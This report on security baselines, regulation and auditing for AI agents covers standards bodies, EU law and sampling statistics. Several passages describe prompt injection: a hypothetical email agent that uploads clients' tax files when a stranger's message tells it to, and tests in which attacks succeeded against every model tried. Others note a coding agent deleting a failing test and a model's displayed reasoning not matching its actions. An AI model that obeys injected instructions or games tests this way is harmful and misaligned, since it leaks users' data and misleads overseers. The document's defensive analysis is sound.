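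NIST's control overlays are meant to give more direct advice on agents, but they are moving slowly. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an annotated outline of one overlay, which covers predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify, such as a program that flags suspicious payments). By early December 2026, nearly sixteen months after proposing the two agent overlays, NIST had listed no draft of either. Anyone can join the project's Slack channel and comment. Even a finished overlay would mostly identify which SP 800-53 controls matter for agents, without specifying any settings.

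NIST could contribute more by listing someone else's agent baseline in its National Checklist Program, where civilian agencies already look.

CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, already publishes exact baselines for two products that change constantly, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, along with free programs that check settings against them, ScubaGear and ScubaGoggles. In October 2026 CISA changed ScubaGear to read settings by calling Microsoft's interfaces directly, which the agency said made the checks faster (Zorz, 2026, *CISA updates ScubaGear and ScubaGoggles, and says Microsoft 365 checks get faster*). A cloud office suite resembles an agent in that the vendor can change it at any time. As far as its published baselines show, CISA has not applied this method to agents, but the method is probably the best example to follow.

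### Industry groups and joint guidance

OWASP, a nonprofit whose volunteers work on software security, published a list of the main risks in agent applications for 2026. Its categories include the misuse of legitimate tools and weaknesses in third-party components, according to Prediction Guard's *MCP server security checklist*. A list of risks helps a community decide what its rules should cover. OWASP has also written a guide for developers who build MCP servers, which covers eight areas from architecture to governance, according to Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*. A baseline, however, is for the people who configure and inspect what developers have built.

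The Coalition for Secure AI works under OASIS Open, an established standards organisation, and its sponsors include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Few groups know more about agents, but the sponsors would be writing rules for their own products. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation has a similar membership, but it can also change what every compliant MCP server has to do, because it has looked after the protocol since Anthropic donated it in December 2025. For example, it could make a login compulsory, which would reach more servers than any hardening guide.

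The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that writes control frameworks for cloud services, has also written one for AI. In 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued joint guidance on agents. Both documents have to stay general because they are for organisations with very different products.

Vendors offer the precise guidance that these groups lack. GitHub's *Build guardrails* explains that automated workflows do not run on Copilot's proposed code changes until someone with write access approves them, unless a repository's administrator turns this protection off. An auditor could check that setting today. But GitHub chose the default, wrote the advice and decides when to change either.

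The table gives each body a rough score. The scores for the CIS Benchmarks and CISA are based on their work on other products, since neither has an agent baseline.

| | Open | Independent | Exact values | Machine checks | Reasons | Versions | Keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS companion guides | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Too early to tell |
| CIS Benchmarks | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
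| NIST agent overlays | Yes | Yes | No | No | No draft | No draft | No |
| CISA cloud baselines | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| OWASP | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
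| Five Eyes guidance | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Vendors' own guidance | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

CISA and the CIS Benchmark communities come closest to being able to write a credible agent baseline. Either could start on an agent product next month with methods it already uses, but keeping the baseline correct would be harder.

### Six months of GitHub releases

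GitHub's Copilot cloud agent allows a direct comparison, because CIS also publishes a benchmark for GitHub. The benchmark's dates below come from CIS's monthly bulletins (2025, 2026). The agent's dates come from GitHub's announcements, including *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) and *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026).

| Date | Change to the agent | CIS GitHub Benchmark |
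|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | | Version 1.1.0 |
| October 2025 | Security checks run automatically on code the agent writes | |
| February 2026 | | Version 1.2.0 |
| March 2026 | Repository administrators can choose which of those checks run | |
| April 2026 | Organisations get central control of the agent's firewall | |
| July 2026 | Company-wide managed settings start to apply to the agent | |

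Version 1.2.0 can't cover the last three changes because CIS published it before GitHub made them. At that rate, a benchmark revised every six months would fall three or four changes behind before each revision. GitHub also renamed the product from coding agent to cloud agent in the spring, so a benchmark's title would have needed correcting too.

The Microsoft 365 benchmark is updated on a similar cycle. OneAdvanced's *What's new in the CIS Microsoft 365 Benchmark v6.0.1* dates version 6.0.0 to 31 October 2025, and Barrett dates version 7.0.0 to 19 May 2026, 200 days later.

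The harm from a late revision depends on what the vendor changed. If the vendor adds a control, as GitHub did in April, the old edition is incomplete but still correct. A changed default is worse, because safe machines may start to fail the check. In *CIS Microsoft Windows 11 Stand-alone v4.0.0 L1*, a user reports that a CIS check expected two built-in accounts to have a permission and found a third, belonging to the print spooler. The user thought the newest version of Windows had added it by default. If the vendor removes a setting, a baseline that still uses it may stop the product from starting, as Codex's discontinued `untrusted` policy would have done.

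### Separating the rule from the setting

No group of volunteers will review every release of a product that changes weekly, even if it meets more often. A community would do better to write rules that don't depend on a specific release.

Such a rule would apply to a class of agents. "The agent can reach only network hosts on the list" should still make sense in two years, even if every setting that enforces it has been renamed. A separate file would record how each product currently meets the rule.

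| Rule for the class | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block hosts that are not on the list | Sandbox on, with `sandbox.network.strictAllowlist` set to `true` | Sandbox on, with a managed list of hosts | Firewall on |
| Users cannot turn off review of risky actions | `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` set to `"disable"` | Managed list of approval policies and sandbox modes, without full access | Workflows wait for a person with write access |

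The last cell shows why the file needs someone who knows the product. GitHub has a control that stops developers from bypassing prompts, but it covers only the programs people use interactively (GitHub, 2026). The cloud agent runs unattended, so it needs a different protection.

The Defense Department already separates general rules from product settings. Its Windows Copilot entry carries the identifier of a general operating system requirement on restricting functions and services, so the department can rewrite the entry without reopening the requirement. CIS took a smaller step in May 2026. Barrett reports that it gave each recommendation in the Microsoft 365 benchmark a permanent identifier that should survive renumbering.

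Vendors are the obvious choice to maintain the product files, since they know about changes before anyone else. They also have the format more or less ready. A company that uses Copilot can put a `managed-settings.json` file in a central repository to override developers' local choices for the settings the file covers. For a baseline, GitHub would accompany each release with a file that matches every class rule to a setting, a value and a minimum version.

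A vendor could of course match a rule to a setting that doesn't really enforce it, by mistake or to save trouble. So someone else has to test the file. The test could run automatically whenever a new version appears:

1. Install the new version on a clean machine and apply the vendor's file.
2. Try what each rule forbids, such as contacting an unlisted host or writing outside the project folder.
3. Try something each rule allows, to make sure that the agent still works.
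4. Publish the results with the version number, and keep recommending the previous version if a rule fails.

Most of these tests wouldn't need a model, because a tester can run the forbidden commands directly in the sandbox, as with Codex. A cloud agent is harder to test, because outsiders can't install it and the vendor may replace it without keeping the old version available. Its tester would have to repeat the checks every day and warn customers when a result changes.

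Automatic tests find only the faults that someone thought to look for. A new feature may also open a route that no rule covers, as MCP servers did for agents with otherwise strict network limits. The community would still have to meet to decide on new rules, and its two-week final review would be an acceptable delay. A small project such as OpenClaw might need help with its file, or the baseline would favour companies that can spare staff for the work.

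Under this arrangement, CIS or CISA could maintain the rules and tests while vendors supply the files. No vendor would then decide alone whether its product passed, and nobody would have to wait six months for the new name when a setting is renamed.

### Competitors in the same room

An agent baseline would bring rival companies together to discuss limits on their products, and antitrust law makes them nervous about such talks. They had a new reason to worry in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to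 wait for one.

The suit's claims are unproven and concern the pace of development. A rule that agents should start with a network allowlist doesn't delay new models, and customers who dislike the rule can change the setting. Still, the worry has some basis. If the leading vendors privately agreed not to sell an agent that works without approval, customers who wanted one could complain that the vendors had stopped competing to provide it.

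Companies can also use standards to shut out rivals. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical cables in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, was not immune from antitrust liability for packing the meeting. Large agent vendors could try something similar with a rule that only a company running its own policy servers could meet. People who run OpenClaw on their own machines would fail it, however carefully they had configured them.

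In the US, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must weigh a standard's benefits against any harm to competition before ruling it illegal. A body that notifies the federal antitrust authorities of its work also faces only actual damages if it loses, instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, it needs an open process with a balance of interests, due process, consensus and a way to appeal. CIS's published descriptions of its consensus process include no way to appeal, so it might have to add one before it could rely on the act for an agent baseline.

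The act protects the organisation, but not participating companies that stand to gain from the result. Vendors would still need ordinary precautions, such as keeping prices and release dates out of the discussion and publishing drafts and objections. It would also be safer for the community to recommend settings and let each vendor decide alone whether to ship them. That means giving up the quickest way to change the defaults, a joint promise by all the vendors. Large customers would have to press for the change instead, as the Air Force did when it bought Windows.

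## What agent baselines would change in regulation

Governments can pressure vendors through laws as well as purchases. Lawmakers usually refer to a document that someone else maintains rather than write security settings themselves, so the effect of an agent baseline would depend on how they referred to it.

### Four ways to refer to a baseline

A legislature could pass a law that names a baseline, such as one that limits agents to an allowlist of network hosts, and requires companies to follow it. Nevada does this with PCI DSS for businesses that take payment cards.

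A law can set a general goal and presume that anyone who follows a recognised standard has met it. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) does this for the security of software and connected devices. Under Article 27, products that follow certain European standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements those standards cover.

Safe harbours, such as Ohio's defence against data breach claims, reward companies for following a standard without requiring them to. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 has one for AI. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

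Courts can also treat a baseline as evidence of reasonable care, even if no statute mentions it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote of some precautions that "their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

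| Method | A company that follows the baseline | A company that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Order by name | Meets its duty | Breaks the law, even if no harm follows |
| Presumption | Is safe unless an authority shows that the product falls short | Has to show that it met the goal another way |
| Safe harbour | Has a defence, or pays less | Loses the reward but breaks no rule |
| Evidence of care | Has a good argument | Has to explain itself |

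Lawmakers also have to decide which edition of a baseline applies. When a US federal regulation incorporates a private standard, it covers only the edition the agency approved until the agency amends the regulation. Nevada's law instead follows each revision of PCI DSS. For agents, a regulation tied to an old edition could require a setting that no longer exists, such as Codex's `untrusted` policy.

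### Secure by default in the European Union

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to vendors, whereas most of the rules described so far oblige customers to change what a vendor ships. It requires manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. Manufacturers and business customers can agree otherwise only for tailor-made products. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

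The EU Cyber Resilience Act doesn't define a secure configuration. Manufacturers must assess the risks of a product's intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, then choose settings that address those risks. The European Commission published guidance on the act in July 2026. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, manufacturers must judge the risks against the level of security the act requires, not against their own risk tolerance or costs.

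The act leaves room for disagreement over Claude Code, which ships with its sandbox off. Anthropic could argue that its reviewing model deals with the risk, and cite the study in which that model blocked many more dangerous commands than people did. A regulator could answer that Codex ships with its sandbox on, so a stricter default is evidently practical. Both arguments are reasonable, and the act doesn't specify a setting that would decide between them, but a recognised baseline could.

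The act also requires manufacturers to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", which is harder still for agents. Its definition of a vulnerability includes a susceptibility that an attacker can exploit, and prompt injection seems to fit. Contestants found successful attacks on all 13 models they tried, so a literal reading could keep all agents off the market. Regulators are unlikely to go that far, because the requirement applies "where applicable" and depends on the risk assessment. Orrick reports that some risk may remain if the manufacturer has dealt with it sufficiently. Vendors would then have to show that limits outside the model, such as a sandbox and narrow credentials, contain an attack that succeeds. An agent baseline could specify which limits are enough.

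### Which agents the act covers

The act covers a "software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions". The Commission's guidance puts software in scope if users obtain it and run it on their side, including browser extensions, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*. Software that runs elsewhere and that people merely access is normally outside the act, unless it supports a product's functions. Applied to agents, those rules probably give these results:

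| Agent | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex on a laptop | Yes | The user installs it |
| Copilot cloud agent | Probably not by itself | It runs on GitHub's machines |
| OpenClaw, downloaded free | Probably not | Nobody charges for it or otherwise makes money from it |
| A paid product built on OpenClaw | Yes, if the customer installs it | The seller becomes the manufacturer |
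| A browser with a built-in agent | Yes, with stricter assessment | The act lists browsers as important products |

For an installed agent, the model may be covered too. Remote processing counts as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. Anthropic's model service appears to meet both conditions for Claude Code. If a small company builds a harness around a model it rents, the model may well not be covered, because the company didn't design it. The law could therefore cover the model in one agent but not in a similar one.

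The gap for free software is awkward because OpenClaw by default runs commands on its owner's machine without approval. A foundation that supports such a project would have lighter duties as an "open-source software steward" and be exempt from the act's fines. This leniency is reasonable, since volunteers might stop publishing software if they faced a manufacturer's duties. But it means the act will do little about many of the exposed agents that Censys counted.

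### Dates and missing standards

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and they must ship secure defaults from 11 December 2027. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to tie the act's dates to when the standards become available. The European Commission nevertheless repeated the 2027 date in July, in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

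Products already on sale by then are exempt from the main duties until they undergo a "substantial modification", which few agents will avoid for long. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that materially alters data flows or adds an interface that outsiders can reach, in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment. Moving all users to a less restrictive default might also trigger the duties, but renaming a setting would not.

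The European Commission requested standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act in February 2025, and the first came out on 18 November 2026. It sets out general principles, and more than 30 standards are in preparation, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Some will cover specific products, such as operating systems, browsers and password managers, but the Commission's examples do not include agents. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported that ETSI, a European standards body, put 17 of the standards up for approval in August.

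A CIS agent baseline would create a presumption of conformity only if a European standards body adopted the text and the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If the standards bodies didn't produce a standard, the Commission could write its own common specifications under certain conditions. The act also requires the Commission to try to take existing European and international standards into account when it requests new ones, so a good community draft could save time.

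A European standards process that took 21 months to produce general principles can't keep up with changes to Claude Code's settings. The standard could include a rule such as "the agent can reach only listed hosts", but the settings would have to stay in the vendors' product files.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These systems include ones used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that screens job applicants will therefore count as high-risk, though a coding agent usually won't.

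Article 15 requires these systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", which describes prompt injection well. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar control, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

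Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a second model that approves actions can't replace the required human oversight. Anthropic's study of professional testers showed that a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts isn't overseeing much either. A standard for agents could require a drill that measures how well people can stop the agent, along with human approval for a few well-chosen actions. This would serve the purpose of Article 14 better than a prompt before every command.

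These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawmakers blamed the "delayed preparation of standards" and slow work by national authorities. In 2023, the Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI Act standards by April 2025. The federal desktop programme also set its deadline too early.

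A company may be able to satisfy part of both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act with the same work. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, provided its declaration of conformity covers the level of protection the AI Act requires. The product must still meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight separately. A baseline limited to sandboxes and networks would therefore leave an employer's agent well short of full compliance.

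ETSI published a general security standard for AI, EN 304 223, in January 2026. Its thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to retirement. For example, developers and operators should give a system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of each permission. This supports using a network allowlist but doesn't specify one. The title "European Standard" doesn't create a presumption of conformity under either act, because that again depends on a listing in the Official Journal. According to the European Union's amendment, codes of practice under the AI Act don't create a presumption either.

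### The United States, Britain and Singapore

The general US federal procurement rules in force in June 2026 omitted the clause on common security configurations. But the defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Defense Department to draw on existing frameworks to write a security framework for the AI it obtains from contractors, and to require that framework through contracts. If the department includes exact settings, the requirement could become a strong incentive to adopt an agent baseline.

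NIST's work on agents doesn't bind private companies. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises clients that NIST's frameworks still often influence purchasing standards and supervisors' expectations, especially in finance. A bank might therefore have to explain why its agents don't follow voluntary guidance.

State AI laws that reward or mention standards mostly refer to general frameworks, as the Texas defence does. Colorado's 2024 act, as first passed, offered a similar defence to companies that followed NIST's AI risk framework or an equivalent, but legislators postponed the act before it took effect. California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice into their safety frameworks. None of these provisions specifies which permissions an agent should have.

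In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so blocking one would take Congress or the courts. The order excluded states' own purchases of AI from the proposed federal law, so even if Congress passed it in that form, a state could still refuse to buy agents that failed a baseline.

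Britain and Singapore rely on voluntary guidance. The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, was the starting point for ETSI's standard and has the same thirteen principles. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched a year later, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access, and to choose the points at which a person must approve its actions. Both documents are a good basis for community rules, but neither specifies the values an auditor should check for.

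### A leak at an accountancy firm

Suppose a small accountancy firm uses an agent to read its email and draft replies. The vendor ships the agent with open network access, and nobody at the firm changes this. Hidden instructions in a stranger's message cause the agent to upload forty clients' tax files to an unknown website. A network allowlist would have blocked the upload.

The clients will probably turn to the firm first, since they entrusted their files to it. In the EU, data protection law requires the firm to have "appropriate technical and organisational measures" and usually to report the leak within 72 hours. The firm may try to recover its losses from the vendor, but the vendor's contract probably limits what the firm can claim.

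Without a recognised baseline, each side in a dispute can hire an expert to support its case. The firm's expert says that customers reasonably expect an email agent to be safe as sold. The vendor's expert points out that the manual explained how to restrict the agent's network access, and that other vendors also ship agents with open access. A court then has to decide what a careful company would have done with a fairly new kind of product.

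US courts sometimes approach this by comparing costs, following *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, *P* becomes the reduction. Say a leak would cost $200,000 and an allowlist would cut its yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. The allowlist is then worth $1,200 a year:

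(0.01 − 0.004) × $200,000 = $1,200

The firm can reasonably go without the list if it has to pay a consultant $3,000 a year to work it out and maintain it, but going without becomes careless once a baseline supplies a tested list that costs $600 a year to maintain. These figures are invented, and courts don't have ones this precise, but the example shows how a voluntary baseline can raise the legal standard of care by making a precaution cheaper.

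Once a baseline exists, the argument is mostly about who departed from it.

| | No recognised baseline | Vendor ships the baseline, firm opens the network | Vendor ships an open network anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Can say there was no accepted default | Strong position, especially if it warned about the change | Weak position; under the EU act, would have to show that its default was secure in another way |
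| Firm | Can say it relied on the product as sold | Weak position, unless it recorded a reason and added another protection | Better claim against the vendor, but clients can ask why it never ran the check |

The baseline has to cover the route the data took. If the agent had emailed the files to the stranger instead, the missing allowlist would prove little, because it wouldn't have caused the loss.

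Even a complete baseline would give the firm only limited legal protection. The EU presumption applies to the manufacturer and doesn't cover how a customer runs the product. Ohio's defence depends on the firm's whole security programme, so a perfectly configured agent doesn't make up for an unsecured file server. The defence in the Texas AI act applies only to violations of that act, which doesn't cover ordinary data leaks.

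### Floor or ceiling

Supporters of giving baselines legal weight argue that small companies need something definite to do. An accountant who can't judge the design of an agent's sandbox can still run a check and keep the result. One group develops the baseline for everyone, so each company doesn't have to repeat the work. A community can revise a baseline in months, while a legislature may take years to change a law.

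Baselines can be updated quickly, but that advantage is lost if a law applies to only one edition. If the law automatically covers future editions, a private group can change companies' legal duties without a parliamentary vote. In the EU, the Commission reviews each standard first, which is more accountable but slow. Supporters' best reply is to put only the slow-changing rules into law and let the baseline's publisher choose the settings. This seems right, but a publisher could still weaken a rule through the settings it accepts, so a regulator should be able to reject them.

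Critics fear that companies will do only the minimum. Once a company has passed the check that protects it in court, further spending brings no legal benefit. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, even member states "cannot impose additional cybersecurity requirements" on the sale of products in matters the act covers. Public and private buyers can still ask for more.

Supporters can answer that many systems, such as the MCP servers without a login, fall far short of the baseline. The risk that it will discourage stronger precautions matters more for the leading vendors, whose products change quickly and who can afford to do more. That risk also depends heavily on how the law uses the baseline. A court that treats it as evidence can still demand a better precaution, as one did in the tugboat case, but a complete safe harbour removes that power. Legislators who want a safe harbour could make it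 expire after a year unless renewed.

Another worry is that large vendors will write rules that only they can meet, as the steel conduit makers tried to do with building standards. Supporters reply that the lack of a common rule already burdens small vendors, because every large customer sends them a different security questionnaire. Both problems are real, but a rule that describes what an agent must be unable to do, and lets any vendor prove compliance with a public test, is harder to rig than one that names a particular architecture.

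Private ownership of a baseline can also restrict access to it. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required access to certain harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. If a CIS baseline had legal force, a small vendor might have to pay for the machine-readable file used to check whether it complies. Publishers can reasonably respond that memberships fund the work. A government that relies on a baseline could pay for everyone's access, as the General Services Administration once did for federal agencies.

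The most serious objection is that a vendor could ship an open agent, publish a hardened configuration, and blame customers who never applied it. The EU act makes this harder because the manufacturer is responsible for the default. To limit that responsibility, the manufacturer might describe the product's intended purpose narrowly, for example as a tool for one trusted user. But the act also covers reasonably foreseeable use, and a vendor can easily foresee that an email agent will read mail from strangers.

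Vendors could ship the allowlist switched on, with only the hosts the agent needs to start. Their best argument for shipping it off is that they don't know which systems a customer will connect, so only the customer can decide which hosts the agent needs. But that only justifies leaving the customer to add the remaining hosts.

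## What an auditor could verify

Before a regulator, court or buyer can rely on a baseline, somebody has to check that a company's agents meet it. An audit could support three claims: that the required settings are in place, that they are enforced while the agent runs, and that the agent behaves acceptably within them. The first two can be true even if the agent behaves unacceptably.

### Three claims and their evidence

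| Claim | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The settings are in place | Configuration files, managed policy, version number | Another policy may override the file, or someone may change it an hour later |
| The limits hold while the agent runs | Attempts to cross them, network and tool logs | The tester may miss a route, and logs may miss traffic |
| The agent behaves acceptably | Repeated trials, records of real work | Trials may not resemble real tasks or attacks, and the vendor may change the model |

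Configuration files are easy to collect, but to support the second claim an auditor has to try something the settings forbid and confirm that it fails. Logs help, but if a proxy recorded no refused connections last month, the agent may never have tried an unlisted host, or its traffic may have bypassed the proxy.

The third claim concerns what the agent does with its access. A coding agent can delete a failing test without leaving its project folder or contacting a forbidden host. Every limit holds, so someone has to look at what the agent did. The model's own explanation is weak evidence, because its displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies agents, recommends relying on execution records instead in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. These records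 include each tool call and its result, the permissions the agent used, and any human approvals.

### One agent, 500 developers

Suppose a company has given Claude Code to 500 developers and adopted Level 2 of the network entry described earlier, which allows connections only to listed hosts and blocks commands from running outside the sandbox. The figures in this example are invented.

The auditor starts with an inventory, because nobody will test an agent that is missing from the list. The company's device management software reports Claude Code on 488 laptops, but the gateway's log shows 503 machines contacting Anthropic's model service. Twelve of the extra machines are laptops whose management software has stopped working. The other three are build servers where one team runs the agent overnight.

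A scanner can read the settings on every machine, so the auditor needs a sample only for the live test, which might take 20 minutes per machine. The auditor picks 60 laptops at random and adds all three servers, since they run unattended. If 25 of the 500 laptops had a fault the scanner couldn't see, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. A sample of 30 would miss them all about one time in five. The company shouldn't choose the sample, because it could pick the laptops of its most careful developers.

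The scan returns results from 498 machines. The auditor records the other five as unchecked rather than as passing. Of the 498, 471 meet every rule, nine run a version of Claude Code that is too old, and 18 have commands that developers excluded from the sandbox.

The company had approved the exclusions on 14 of those 18 machines, mostly for database drivers that can't use the proxy. The other four developers had added theirs without asking. Three of the approvals have expired. Two other approvals cover developers whose agents can read the customer database. An excluded command can reach any host, so those two laptops are the most urgent finding so far, and a headline of "95 percent compliant" would omit them.

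For the live test, the auditor repeats the connection checks from the network entry and tries connecting directly to an IP address, which might bypass the proxy. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using both people and AI systems to test controls before deployment, but using AI systems only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems.

Two of the 60 laptops can reach an unlisted host, although both passed the scan. Their developers had signed in with accounts from a firm the company recently bought, so Claude Code fetched that firm's looser policy from Anthropic's servers and used it instead of the file the scanner had read. Two in 60 suggests that about 17 of the 500 laptops have the fault, but the sample is small and the number could be as high as 50 or so. The company can look up who else uses the old accounts and have the next scan check which policy is in force.

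The auditor's report should give a separate conclusion for each claim. Here the settings were in place on 471 of 503 machines, with five unchecked, and the network limit held on 58 of the 60 sampled laptops. The auditor can't draw a conclusion about the agent's behaviour, because nobody has tested it yet. The report should also state the date, the version of the agent and the edition of the baseline. AIUC suggests listing the changes that would require a new assessment, such as a different model, a new tool or wider credentials.

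### How long a change goes unseen

Settings can drift the day after the auditor leaves. If a setting changes at a random time between two checks, it goes unseen on average for half the interval:

average time unseen = time between checks ÷ 2

If two laptops a week drift from the baseline and the company repairs each one as soon as a check finds it, the number out of compliance on a typical day is two times the average number of weeks that drift goes undetected.

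| Checks | Average time unseen | Faulty laptops on a typical day |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | About 52 |
| Quarterly | 6 to 7 weeks | About 13 |
| Daily | Half a day | Usually none |

With yearly checks, about a tenth of the company's laptops would be out of compliance with the baseline at any given time, even if the company fixed every fault the auditor found.

Daily checks can still miss short changes. If a developer excludes a command from the sandbox for three hours, a daily check at a random time has only a one in eight chance of catching it. A scan that always runs at night will never catch a change made and reversed in the afternoon. To catch these, the company needs a record of each change as it happens, stored where the developer can't edit it. It should also run the scan after every vendor update, since an update can change all 500 laptops at once.

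### Why behaviour needs statistics

An auditor needs many trials to test whether a model resists a malicious instruction, and a way to interpret the results, because the model may resist 99 times and follow the instruction on the hundredth. Testing a proxy should take fewer trials, since one that blocks an unlisted host today should also block it tomorrow.

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials show no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

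(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent.

Even a 1 percent failure rate would mean five successful attacks a month if each of the 500 developers' agents read one hostile web page a month. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

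Repeating a scenario adds less evidence than testing a new one. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, no attack succeeded against the Claude models with a reviewing model on, across 72 scenarios tried ten times each. If all 720 attempts are independent, the upper limit on each model's attack success rate is about 0.4 percent. If every attempt at a scenario would have had the same result, the attempts count as only 72 trials, and the limit is about 4 percent. The appropriate limit is probably between the two.

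The limit applies only to the tested model. When the vendor replaces that model, the old trials put no upper bound on the new one's failure rate. A new system prompt or an extra tool can also make the limit invalid, so an audit report should list these changes as reasons to retest.

The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the test attacks, but an attacker can write new ones, as CAISI did in its hijacking tests. An auditor can give skilled testers time to write new attacks for the agent and report how long they tried before one worked. This measures the testers' effort but doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate. The rule of three works better for mistakes in ordinary work, if the auditor draws the trials at random from tasks like the company's.

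### What current certificates cover

Vendors already offer buyers several kinds of assurance. The company that wants the certificate or report normally pays for the assessment.

| Scheme | What it examines | How often | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent product and its maker's controls | Yearly audit, tests at least quarterly | Coding agents include Lovable and Cursor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Yearly audits, with full recertification in the third year | About 350 organisations, by one estimate |
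| SOC 2 Type II | Whether an organisation's security controls worked | Each report covers 6 to 12 months | No public register |
| STAR for AI | A questionnaire, plus an outside certificate at Level 2 | Varies with the certificate | At least four companies by May 2026 |

AIUC-1 is the only one of these built around testing an agent. AIUC wrote its 51 requirements. Outside auditors examine the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and then issues the certificate. Lovable (2026) announced on 22 July that it was the first coding agent platform to earn one. Cursor, another coding agent, followed. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras describes an audit by the firm Schellman and two rounds of tests with several thousand scenarios.

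A buyer could infer a fairly low upper limit on the failure rate from several thousand scenarios, but only if they know how many failed. Moras writes that Cursor passed the requirements, though it may still have failed some scenarios. Cursor offers the detailed results in a separate report. The testers used "a representative enterprise configuration", and a customer's own settings may be looser. AIUC likewise says that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer has configured the product properly.

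The standard is also less strict than a baseline about which restrictions an agent needs. Its July 2026 text requires safeguards against unauthorised actions, but lists sandboxes that limit access to files, networks and credentials as something a company "may" add. Human approval for sensitive tools is also optional. A certified agent might therefore run without the sandbox that a Level 1 entry would require.

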